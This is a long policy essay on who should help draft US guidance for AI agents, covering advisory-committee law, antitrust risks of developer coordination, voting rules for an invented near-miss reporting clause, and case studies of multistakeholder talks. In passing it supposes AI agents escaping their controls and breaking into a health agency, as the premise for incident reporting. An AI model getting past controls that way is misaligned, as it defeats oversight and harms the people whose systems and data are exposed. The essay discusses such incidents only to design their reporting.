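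A cap on each side's share of the seats would help too. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, has a long-standing test of balance under which no single interest holds more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. The cap depends on how members are classified, however, and a consultancy that earns most of its income from developers might register as an independent expert.

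### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

When a US agency sets up the group itself, the Federal Advisory Committee Act may also regulate who belongs to it. Congress passed the act in 1972, partly because it worried that industry was using advisory panels to influence officials in private. An agency must give a committee covered by the act a charter, keep its membership "fairly balanced" in points of view, announce its meetings in advance, make its minutes and papers available, and normally let the public attend. The agency can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, but must give its reasons.

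The balance requirement is hard to enforce. In 1989 consumer groups sued over a federal food safety committee that had no consumer advocates on it, and lost. One of the two judges in the majority thought the committee was balanced enough, and the other thought courts had no workable way to judge balance.

A group's name does not affect whether the act applies. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a report for Congress, explain that task forces, working groups and councils can all be advisory committees because they serve the same practical purpose. Under the current regulation in the eCFR, the official online code of federal rules, the test is whether a statute established the group, or the president or an agency official "established or utilized" it, to obtain its advice.

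"Utilized" has a narrow meaning here. The Justice Department used to ask a committee of the American Bar Association, a private lawyers' body, for its opinion of possible judges. According to the legal guide *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, the Supreme Court held in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989) that the department had not "utilized" the committee in the sense Congress intended. Officials now ask whether the government manages or controls the group. According to official answers reproduced by FindLaw, a town-hall meeting stays outside the act even if the audience starts to agree, because the agency doesn't manage or control the audience.

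| Arrangement | Does the act apply? |
|---|---|
| An agency head sets up a panel of company executives to recommend a reporting rule | Yes |
| An agency asks several experts for their individual views | No |
| Companies form their own body and send its text to an agency | No, unless the agency manages or controls the body |
| Only federal employees belong to the group | No |
| The National Academy of Sciences creates the committee | No, though separate rules on balance and openness apply |

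A consortium can fall outside the act if its members mainly do joint research, or if they comment individually rather than as a group. NIST could plausibly claim both for its consortium, because the members sign research agreements and NIST credited members of Task Group 8 with "feedback", not joint recommendations. But NIST established the consortium, so its position would be much weaker if it asked a task group for agreed advice on what the guidance should contain. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* acknowledges that it is sometimes unclear whether the act should apply to a particular body.

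An agency that convenes a group itself may have to balance the membership and open the meetings. It avoids both requirements if it waits for the companies to form their own body and then uses that body's text, so agencies have an awkward incentive to wait. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could supply such a text.

Unless a statute or the president provides otherwise, even a well-balanced advisory committee may only advise, and a federal official has to decide. An agency could still promise to publish the committee's text either in full or not at all, as long as the agency remained free to refuse the text.

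### Who pays for non-profits' time

A specialist who spends one day a week on drafting for six months uses about 26 working days, more than a tenth of a working year. An agency can pay travel costs, but the specialist's salary is the larger expense.

California's Public Utilities Commission can order a utility to pay the reasonable costs of a consumer group that made a "substantial contribution" to a decision, such as one on electricity prices. The utility supplies the money but doesn't choose who gets it. However, the group is paid only afterwards, and only if the commission thinks it contributed, so it risks its own money and has some reason to avoid arguments the commission won't like. A fixed payment at the start would suit a drafting group better. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and someone with no stake in the text could distribute the money.

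Evaluators raise a different problem because many already depend on money connected with the industry. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is hostile to Anthropic, points out that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The piece also claims that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

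Neither connection is evidence that anyone changed a finding. If the Accenture figure is right, that connection is the more serious concern, because a firm would find it hard to vote against a billion-dollar client. Members should at least disclose any funder that supplies more than, say, a tenth of their income, and the convener should count an evaluator that depends heavily on developers as being on their side.

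### What may stay confidential

The group needs separate secrecy rules for the facts members bring and the text they write. A developer's account of an escaped agent may have to stay secret, but the group's membership, agenda, drafts and votes rarely need to.

A drafting group could ask a neutral body to collect reports of agent incidents in confidence and remove identifying details before publishing anything, as NASA, the US space agency, does for aviation. Since 1976, US pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report near-misses to NASA instead of to the regulator that could penalise them. Anonymity would be harder to preserve for agent incidents when only a handful of companies train such agents.

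Evaluators with contracts may see a developer's logs when rights groups can't. If an evaluator then says that a 72-hour deadline is impossible but can't explain why, the rights groups can't check the claim. The group writing the guidance could forbid members to rely on evidence that others can't see, or let one person chosen by the rights groups read it under a confidentiality agreement. Even evaluators may see less than they expected. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies which promised evaluators the same access as employees have held some of it back, partly to protect their intellectual property.

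### What competitors may discuss

Developers in a drafting group are rivals, and section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition (or antitrust) statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those made solely to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint promise to slow development could look like a restriction on output. Companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables would face much less legal risk.

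A safety motive is not necessarily a defence under competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the rule of reason doesn't allow the argument that competition itself is harmful.

The issue reached court again in autumn 2026. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Six days later, four paying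 users of the companies' chatbots filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in California.

The plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve competing products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they want an injunction and triple damages, and rely entirely on public statements and press reports. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also accept that a company may slow down on its own or ask the government for regulation, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

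The plaintiffs have a difficult case on the facts reported so far. A chief executive who publicly agrees that AI should advance more slowly hasn't necessarily committed his company to anything. Sam Altman of OpenAI did promise to admit outside evaluators, but that promise doesn't restrict output. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. But OpenAI confirmed that it had been talking to Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and the plaintiffs might obtain records of those talks if the case proceeds.

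### The waiver that Anthropic's chief executive wants

Amodei anticipated the legal problem, writing that the government could help by mediating talks between the companies, or would at least need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs now cite this as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said OpenAI didn't need a waiver to discuss safety and compared the talks to cooperation between airlines, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

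Officials were mostly unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Miller, a practising lawyer, also thinks that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

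Amodei and his critics may both be right, because they may be referring to different kinds of discussion. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. That statement covers details of attacks and defences, but not necessarily talks about when to release a model or how fast to develop it. Agreed limits on training, which Amodei wants to discuss, are much riskier under antitrust law. The scope of the request is also disputed. Amodei asked for a "narrow" waiver, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

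The companies have a reasonable complaint about uncertainty. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, and the head of its antitrust division has invited AI developers to bring their concerns. But neither a favourable answer nor a waiver from the FTC would stop customers from suing, as the *Buist* plaintiffs have done.

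Protection against private lawsuits generally has to come from Congress. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. By mid-September it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg source quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. As described, the bill would cover a discussion of near-misses but not an agreement to train more slowly. The Defense Production Act already lets the government approve voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participating companies a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic.

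A group that drafts government guidance on incident reports already has fairly good protection under competition law. Companies may generally join together to ask a government for rules, even rules that would hurt their competitors. That protection is weaker in a private standards body. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that they had no antitrust immunity, even though many states and cities routinely turned the code into law.

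The group should still keep release dates, prices and plans for computing power off its agenda, and have a competition lawyer at its meetings. It should also expect members to use competition law as an excuse to avoid discussing some proposals. If a rights group proposes that developers stop training after a serious near-miss, the developers' lawyers may say that rivals can't discuss a joint pause. That could be sound advice, but it would keep the strongest proposal out of the discussion. The agency could avoid this by asking each company separately for its views on a pause and then deciding for itself.

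### Four decision rules applied to an invented clause

In this invented example, a twelve-member group of seven developers, three evaluators and two rights groups drafts a clause on reporting near-misses to the government. The agency has said it will either publish whatever clause the group adopts as written or reject it entirely. If the group adopts nothing, the guidance won't mention near-misses.

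| Members | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Seven developers | "Developers should consider sharing significant near-misses with the government, in confidence and where appropriate." |
| Three evaluators | "Developers should report every near-miss to the government within 30 days, with the logs needed to establish its cause." |
| Two rights groups | "Developers should report every near-miss to the government within 72 hours, tell anyone whose data or systems were at risk, and publish a summary every three months." |

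The next table shows a plausible result under each rule, assuming that the developers vote together.

| Rule | Who has power | Likely clause |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, 7 votes | The developers can pass a text alone | The developers' wording, unchanged |
| Two-thirds, 8 votes | The developers need one ally, and the other five can block together | "Developers should report significant near-misses to the government in confidence within 90 days, with a short account of the cause." |
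| Consensus | Any member can block | "Developers should learn from near-misses and share useful lessons with the government." |
| Independent chair | No member can block, but the chair owes everyone reasons | "Developers should report a near-miss to the government within 30 days if an agent got past a control or a person had to stop it. The government should publish anonymous summaries every year." |

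Under a simple majority, the developers do not need to compromise. The other five members can vote against the clause, but their main hope is to persuade a developer to change sides. They would need to persuade two to pass a text of their own.

The two-thirds rule helps the five only if they vote together. The developers will probably first approach the evaluators, whose proposal is closer to their own, and can offer a deadline and an account of the cause in return for one vote. Each evaluator knows that if it holds out, another may accept. If one of them earns much of its income from a developer, the rule offers little more protection than a simple majority. If the five block the clause, the guidance will not cover near-misses, which might suit the developers. The threat to block gives the five more leverage if the developers want a clause they can cite in court.

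Consensus gives a rights group the same veto as OpenAI would have, but it tends to remove anything that matters to somebody. One developer rejects any deadline. The rights groups reject "significant" and "in confidence", because a company could cite those words to justify keeping quiet. What remains is a sentence that nobody can break. (Standards bodies usually mean something less strict by consensus, namely that no important interest maintains its opposition to a substantial point. A chair working under that definition could overrule one stubborn developer, but also one rights group.)

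An independent chair, like the chairs of the European code, can choose a clause that no side proposed. In this case, the chair might reject the 72-hour deadline because developers need time to find the cause, and reject the word "significant" because each company would interpret it differently. Anonymous summaries would give the public some information without exposing a company that reports honestly. But the result depends heavily on who the chair is. A chair more sympathetic to the developers could adopt their wording and still give respectable reasons, so the members should expect to fight mainly over the appointment.

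Although the rights groups are co-writers only because they can vote, they gain less from voting under a simple majority rule than from this chair, whose only duty to them is to give reasons.

Changing the membership can matter as much as changing the rule. If the agency invited two more rights groups, the developers would have seven votes out of fourteen and could no longer pass a text alone. Under the two-thirds rule, they would need three allies instead of one. With the original membership, the group could also require a majority within each category, so that a clause needed four developers, two evaluators and both rights groups. But with only two rights groups, either one could block any clause. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, uses a related system that gives its economic, social and environmental chambers equal shares of the vote.

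### Dissents, comment records and review dates

A member that loses a vote can at least publish its objections. If the rights groups in the example lost under a simple majority, they could attach a paragraph saying that the clause lets each company decide which near-misses are significant. A judge or auditor who later used the guidance would know that two members thought the clause too weak. But members who expect to publish a dissent may try less hard to compromise. Developers might also speak less freely if a dissent could reveal what they said, so the group should let dissenters criticise the text but not disclose confidential evidence.

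A comment record that names each commenter would protect people outside the group as well. The main drawback is the staff time it would take. If an official spent 20 minutes on each of the 1,400 comments that NIST received on its Cyber AI Profile, the work would take about 467 hours, or nearly twelve weeks for one person. Answering similar comments together would cut this considerably, as long as the official didn't merge opposing requests. Companies might also leave sensitive facts out of comments published under their names. The agency could accept those facts in a confidential annex and publish only the request and the agency's reply.

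A bad first version does less harm if it has a fixed review date, because the losing side knows when it can try again. Calling the text a "living document" or "version 1.0" doesn't set a date. In the example, the group could agree to meet again after a year and count the near-misses developers had reported. If there were hardly any reports in a year when agents often escaped their controls, that would be good evidence against the word "significant". The burden of a review falls mainly on the smaller members, who have to find the time and money to argue the same points again. Companies may also put off building a reporting system if they expect the rules to change.

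The group also has to decide what happens if the review ends without agreement. Automatic expiry favours members who would rather have no clause, even though it seems to guarantee a fresh look. If the group had adopted the chair's version and then needed a two-thirds vote to renew it, any five members could have let it lapse, and the group includes seven developers. It would be safer to keep the old clause in force until the group agrees on a replacement.

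## Whether a seat for civil society improves the text

Rules on membership and voting matter only if civil society's presence improves the guidance. No study seems to have compared AI guidance that civil society co-wrote with similar guidance that it only commented on. Most of the evidence is about texts on privacy, labour and the environment, and people who cite it use "better" in at least three different senses.

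| Sense of "better" | What it would mean for a clause on reporting near-misses | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | The clause covers the events that matter and asks for steps that work on a real training run | Later incidents that the clause did or didn't anticipate |
| More legitimate | People whom an agent could harm had a fair part in the decision | Who took part, with what power, and whether they stayed |
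| More widely followed | Developers actually report near-misses | Counts of reports, checked against known incidents |

The three senses of "better" can conflict. For example, every developer could follow a clause that requires nothing. Rights groups often mean a fourth thing by it, that the text protects people more. But people disagree about how much protection they want and what they would give up for it, so a stricter text isn't automatically better in any of the first three senses.

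### The argument for joint drafting

The case for giving civil society a seat has five steps:

1. Officials lack facts that developers hold.
2. Developers gain from weak or vague duties, so officials can't simply rely on their advice.
3. Civil society has knowledge or interests that offset this.
4. A seat during drafting has more effect than a later comment.
5. Officials, developers and civil society will therefore write better guidance together than officials would with developers alone.

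Officials lack facts, but they could get many of them without letting others help write the guidance. An agency can test models, hire engineers or ask the legislature for the power to demand records. Giving a company a seat also doesn't oblige it to reveal anything. For *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes (2014) interviewed participants in talks on "Do Not Track", a browser setting meant to tell websites that a user doesn't want to be tracked. Companies and privacy advocates made inconsistent factual claims, and after more than two years they still hadn't agreed on what "tracking" meant.

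Still, drafters learn some facts only when an engineer reads a proposed sentence and explains why it wouldn't work. Kallina and colleagues note that much guidance on responsible AI has had little input from commercial practice, and that practitioners often find it too abstract to use. This is a good reason to show engineers every draft, but it doesn't mean their employers need a vote.

Developers can have reasons to want strict duties. A careful company loses business if its rivals skimp on safety, and OpenAI has publicly asked for a regulator. But a company can sincerely want strict rules in general and still ask for discretion wherever a rule would burden it most. It may also prefer strict rules on points where it already complies and its competitors don't.

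The third step assumes that civil society organisations know what affected people need. In MSI Integrity's *Rethinking MSIs*, a researcher who has studied such groups for years observes that those with seats are mostly large international or capital-city organisations, and that few have direct links to the affected communities or see representing them as their role. But a group doesn't have to represent people perfectly to notice something officials have missed. The Denver residents who explained why people used overpriced local shops knew something the planners didn't. The objection is a good reason to choose groups that handle complaints or work with victims, rather than to exclude civil society altogether.

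A seat plausibly has more effect than a comment, because drafters usually fix the scope early and are reluctant to reopen it. However, the finding that business comments predict changes to US regulations shows only that comments from others have little visible effect. Giving those commenters seats might have little effect too, especially if decisions need only a simple majority.

Joint drafting could produce worse guidance even if the first four steps are right. The participants might take longer and settle on something weaker than officials would have written alone, and civil society's presence might make the guidance look better than it is. Supporters can reply that officials rarely write alone. If developers already influence the text informally, it is a compromise either way, and leaving civil society out only removes one of the parties. Whether the seat improves the text therefore depends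 on what would have happened without it, and few of the available cases show that.

### The facial-recognition talks

The most discouraging case began in February 2014, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, brought companies and privacy advocates together to write a voluntary code of conduct for commercial facial recognition. In June 2015, nine advocates walked out, from organisations including the ACLU, the Consumer Federation of America and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. According to the joint statement published by EFF (2015), no privacy advocate who had taken part in the full process stayed.

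The advocates wanted companies to get people's permission before using facial recognition on them in many contexts. When the companies didn't agree, the advocates proposed requiring permission in an extreme case, where a company that a person has never heard of tracks her as she walks down a public street and identifies her by name. The companies rejected that too. EFF pointed out that Illinois and Texas already required permission for commercial systems.

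Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, one of the nine, blamed the trade associations. In CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, he said that most leading companies turned on facial recognition only if a customer opted in, and that their associations had taken a less protective position than the companies had. If he was right, NTIA might have done better to insist on hearing from the companies directly, because an association has to satisfy all its members, including those with the most to lose.

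The talks continued without the advocates. An industry group quoted in AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) said the remaining participants could agree on transparency, notice, data security and some control over the sharing of face data. They finished a year later. In a joint statement reproduced in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016), consumer and privacy advocates complained that the drafters merely "encouraged" companies to "consider" matters such as whether face data could affect someone's access to a job or credit. The drafters gave no advice on how to weigh them. They also encouraged companies to let people control the sharing of their face data, but only sharing with unaffiliated companies that didn't already have it, and they didn't define "control". They didn't mention asking for consent.

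The advocates had already left in protest and were unlikely to praise the result, but the wording they quote is weak. It is less clear whether their departure made it weaker. The terms industry said it would accept in June 2015 already included control over sharing, so the advocates might have gained better definitions by staying, but probably not a consent rule.

This failure is mainly evidence about legitimacy. The central dispute was over whether companies should have to ask permission before using facial recognition on people, so more accurate information about how the technology worked wouldn't have settled it. Bedoya said that nobody could call the process "multistakeholder" without the consumer groups. By leaving, the groups made it harder for the companies to claim public support.

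Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America argued in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (Grant, 2015) that companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might limit their business. Kaminski (2016), in *When the Default Is No Penalty*, makes a similar argument using the contract law idea of a penalty default. This is a rule that applies if the parties agree on nothing, and it is unpleasant enough to make the better-informed party negotiate and reveal what it knows. American companies faced little federal privacy law, so if the talks failed, they could mostly carry on as before. Kaminski suggests they might even have seen a code as the penalty.

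The laws in Illinois and Texas did little to change this, because a company could obey them there and still refuse to ask permission in the other 48 states. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI came closer to a penalty default, since the Commission could impose common rules if the drafters failed. The US key practices on AI agents had nothing comparable. A rights group that took part in drafting them would have had much the same problem as the advocates at NTIA, though the summer's incidents had at least embarrassed the developers.

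### Where companies and advocates did agree

NTIA had more success with an earlier code on mobile apps, under which app makers would give users a short notice of the data they collected and shared. After more than a year of talks, the ACLU, Consumer Action and the World Privacy Forum reached agreement with industry participants including Intuit and the App Developers Alliance, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Is "Compromise" a Dirty Word?* (2013). Verizon's *How the NTIA convened a multi-stakeholder group to draft a mobile app* gives a similarly favorable account.

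Both organisations had reasons to welcome the agreement. The Future of Privacy Forum took part in the talks and counts itself among the privacy groups, although technology companies help to fund it. Neither account shows how many app makers adopted the notice or whether users understood it, so we can't tell from them whether the text was more widely followed or more accurate. But the ACLU and Consumer Action later walked out of the facial-recognition talks, so they weren't willing to accept just anything to reach agreement.

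The two sets of talks suggest that companies will agree more readily to disclose what they do than to stop doing it. In the facial-recognition talks, too, industry was willing to discuss transparency and notice. If the same is true for AI agents, a rights group has a better chance of securing a standard form for incident reports than a rule requiring developers to suspend training after an incident.

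Companies and non-profits have also written about AI safety together. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting that Columbia University and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, held in San Francisco in November 2024. Twelve people spent six weeks writing a 40-page background paper before more than 45 people met for a day. The listed co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral as well as the AI Now Institute, which often criticizes the industry. They produced a research agenda and a list of safety tools that developers of open models have or still need, and these informed France's AI summit in February 2025.

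This shows that a mixed group can write something detailed in a few months, whereas the Do Not Track talks stalled for years over a definition. But the organisers had campaigned for openness in AI since 2023 and presumably attracted people who broadly agreed with them. The group also wrote a research agenda, which requires companies to give up very little. François and colleagues don't measure whether the summit's organisers changed anything because of it, and they acknowledge that the communities most affected by AI harms still lack adequate ways to take part.

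### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Access Now left the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020, after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that the Partnership hadn't changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically.

The letter also describes a disagreement that a larger role might not have resolved. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* reports that the Partnership had published an explanation of facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. An organisation whose members include large technology companies was unlikely to endorse a ban. The resignation is therefore better evidence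 about which positions such a body can take than about whether a seat helps with more technical advice.

Access Now had earlier praised that same explanation as an important contribution to the debate, in a comment published by the Partnership on AI. A researcher at Amnesty International said the Partnership's meetings had been critical to Amnesty's own analysis of the technology, according to another Partnership announcement. The Partnership chose which comments to publish, so neither is an independent assessment. But they suggest that rights groups learn things in these meetings that they can use elsewhere. Even a group that doesn't change the guidance may leave better informed about what companies can do.

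### The study of 40 initiatives

MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of a Harvard Law School project, published the largest study of joint standard-setting, *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, in 2020. It examines multi-stakeholder initiatives (MSIs) such as Fairtrade International and the Forest Stewardship Council, in which companies and civil society jointly set international standards that affect human rights. Over ten years, the researchers interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings, and analysed more than 1,500 pages of policies and procedures from 40 initiatives.

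Of the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98 percent included both civil society and industry, but the researchers' other findings were less encouraging.

| What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Seats for affected people, such as farm workers | 13 percent of initiatives had any, and none gave them a majority |
| Living wages, in eight supply-chain initiatives | More than half mentioned or loosely encouraged a living or fair wage, but only one required a living wage by a fixed time |
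| Monitoring reports | Only half of the reviewed initiatives that monitored their members published the reports online |
| Complaints | Almost a third had no complaints procedure, and 7 of the 27 that did disclosed specific outcomes |
| Effects on affected people, in the 20 oldest initiatives | Only 5 had measured these directly in the previous five years |

MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives were useful for learning and building trust but had failed to protect human rights or hold companies to account. It also warned that many of their standards were vague, optional or narrower than their names implied, so consumers and officials might wrongly think the problem had been dealt with.

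The researchers' evidence is strongest on legitimacy and on how the initiatives check compliance. Weak checking makes it hard to tell how many of the more than 10,000 participating companies follow the standards.

The study is much weaker evidence of how a civil society seat affects the wording. Nearly every initiative had such a seat, so the researchers couldn't compare texts written with and without one. A weak rule on wages might still be stronger than what the companies would have written alone. Forestry would allow a better test, because environmental groups helped found the Forest Stewardship Council, while the American forest industry started the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. Both were among the 40 initiatives, so a researcher could compare their early rules on the same subjects, such as clear-cutting.

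The evidence has other limits. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-For-Purpose Datasets* explains that the underlying data come from policies and public materials, which may differ from what the initiatives do in practice. The researchers invited all 40 initiatives to review the data, and 21 responded. Only one, the Global Network Initiative, specialised in technology, and it deals with government demands for censorship and surveillance, not AI safety.

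Bennett Freeman, who helped found or run several of the initiatives, replied in the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* that their founders wanted to supplement the law where governments could not or would not act, and to set a baseline for holding companies to account, but never meant to replace governments. He also argued that it is hard to prove an abuse was prevented, since rights that weren't violated and lives that were saved are hard to count.

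Freeman is right that a body shouldn't be judged by a standard its founders never set. But only a quarter of the oldest initiatives had recently tried to measure their success, and the difficulty of measuring it doesn't explain why so few had. He also conceded several design flaws, including the lack of trade unions on the board of the Fair Labor Association, which deals with workers' rights. Their absence supports the complaint that the civil society groups with seats may not be the ones the affected people would have chosen.

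### What happens inside companies

Kallina and colleagues provide newer evidence on AI, but they studied how companies develop products, not how government guidance is written. They analysed guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveyed 130 AI practitioners, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each.

Twenty-six of the 29 organisations expected participation to rebalance decision-making power, and 22 expected it to help anticipate risks. In practice, companies mostly consulted people whose opinions affected sales. Typical users took part in 58 percent of the projects in the survey and the general public in 4 percent, although 28 percent of respondents expected their system to affect the public. Only 11 percent said their company involved outsiders to give affected people some control over the system.

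Companies also tended to involve outsiders late, usually to test a prototype or check that the product was easy to use. None of the ten interviewees described setting a system's objectives with its users or other people it would affect. Eight saw possible conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what outsiders might tell it.

Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant link between expecting a system to affect a group and involving that group, but the numbers are too small to rule one out. Their percentages imply that three of the 37 respondents who expected to affect the public involved it, compared with two of the other 93. The sample also leans heavily towards men and Europeans, and more than three-quarters of respondents had worked on AI for three years or less. People interested in participation were probably more likely to answer, so practice in other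 companies may be worse.

The study supports two steps of the argument for joint drafting. Companies left to themselves rarely consult people who are affected by their products but don't pay for them, so officials who hear only from companies will probably miss some harms. The study also supports the claim that people who join late can change less. But the researchers didn't test whether more participation led to safer products or better guidance. They recommend that researchers, practitioners and regulators write guidance together and that civil society have real power in the process, but this is their judgement, not a survey finding.

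One of their smaller findings fits Kaminski's argument. About 17 percent of respondents working on systems for regulated industries said an outside party had assessed the risks, compared with under 2 percent of those working on systems for unregulated ones. Regulated industries differ in other ways, such as the harm a mistake can do, but the gap suggests that companies allow outside assessments more often when a regulator might ask about them.

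### Company money, staff time and co-optation

A civil society group is co-opted when taking part changes the group more than the group changes the text. A non-profit might soften its criticism to keep its seat, or avoid a subject that upsets a donor. In another post in the *Rethinking MSIs* series, MSI Integrity compares companies in these initiatives to foxes who guard the henhouse and also designed it. On this view, the rules favour the companies before civil society arrives, even if no individual acts in bad faith.

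Funding is the most obvious route. In 2017 the American think tank New America, which had received millions of dollars from Google, parted with a team that researched monopoly power soon after the team's director praised a European fine on the company. New America blamed his conduct towards colleagues and denied acting for Google. Outsiders couldn't know whether this was true, and that doubt is itself damaging. If a group funded by developers accepts a weak clause on near-misses, its allies won't know whether it was persuaded or was protecting its budget.

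Refusing company money doesn't remove the problem, because foundations have priorities too and evaluators also depend on developers for access. A public fund would help with money but not with access. Evaluators would need a legal right to access, or at least a contract that the developer couldn't cancel over an unwelcome finding.

Staff shortages probably harm civil society's everyday work more than donors do. On the main European AI standards committee, for example, company employees and consultants far outnumber civil society representatives, and fees can widen such gaps. Tene and Hughes describe a "pay-to-play" barrier in the Do Not Track talks that may have favoured richer participants, although the organisers admitted some people, including a graduate student, as invited experts.

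Delay makes civil society's shortage of resources worse. MSI Integrity found that participants who resisted change could use procedure to drag out decisions and exhaust those resources. EFF said that staying in the NTIA talks was no longer an effective use of its resources. A convener could limit the damage by setting a fixed end date, but companies can wait it out unless that date brings a consequence they want to avoid.

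Officials can also benefit from participation that leads to no decisions, because it can make an agency look active for years. Jonathan Mayer, the graduate student in the Do Not Track talks, told Tene and Hughes that governments like such processes because "it's so easy to call for" a dialogue without taking a position.

### Evaluators and rights groups

Civil society may also disagree about which risks count. Suppose a company's facial-recognition system makes more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with white men. An evaluator would measure the difference and might recommend that the company reduce it before release. Access Now would still object to police using the improved system to watch a crowd, because better accuracy makes surveillance more effective. In its letter to the Partnership, Access Now rejected a risk-based approach and asked for "red lines", meaning bans on certain uses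 whatever the test results.

Evaluators and privacy groups can also conflict over AI agents. Evaluators investigating an incident want developers to keep detailed logs, as the October key practices recommend. If the agent broke into a health agency, those logs may contain patients' records, which a privacy group would want the developer to delete quickly. Both requests are reasonable, but a drafting group with an evaluator and no privacy group might never notice the conflict and could recommend keeping all the logs.

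Part of the disagreement is about priorities. At Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, civil society representatives urged governments to focus on risks to people's rights, according to a document that Kallina and colleagues analysed. Many safety non-profits would put loss of control over AI first. Drafters have limited time, so covering one subject may leave less time for the other. The choice can affect what developers must do, as in the final European code of practice, which requires every signatory with a high-risk model to assess loss of control but not discrimination.

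Evaluators have an advantage over rights groups because they use the same technical terms as developers and can propose a test where a rights group proposes a principle. They also have less reason to threaten a company's whole product. A convener who wants agreement will therefore find evaluators easier to work with, and may treat their consent as the consent of civil society as a whole. Giving each group its own seat would prevent that, but it would also let developers bargain with whichever group is easier to satisfy.

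François and colleagues suggest that some of the distance comes from vocabulary and habit. They found that people who work on online safety and people who work on responsible AI use different terms and lists of harms, which makes it harder to share what they know. Common definitions would help with this, for example by settling whether "incident" includes a discriminatory decision, but they wouldn't help much with the argument over bans.

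### Campaigning from outside

Rights groups can change what companies do without having a seat. Biometric Update's *Large coalition of groups calls on tech giants* reports that by early 2019 a large coalition was publicly pressing technology companies not to sell facial recognition to governments. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and two days later Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, according to Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* (2020). Neither the NTIA talks nor the Partnership on AI had produced a commitment as firm.

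The campaign deserves only part of the credit. The announcements came during mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when selling surveillance tools to the police had suddenly become embarrassing. But the campaigners had a clear demand ready that a company could meet at once. Amazon still chose the length of the suspension and could have ended it.

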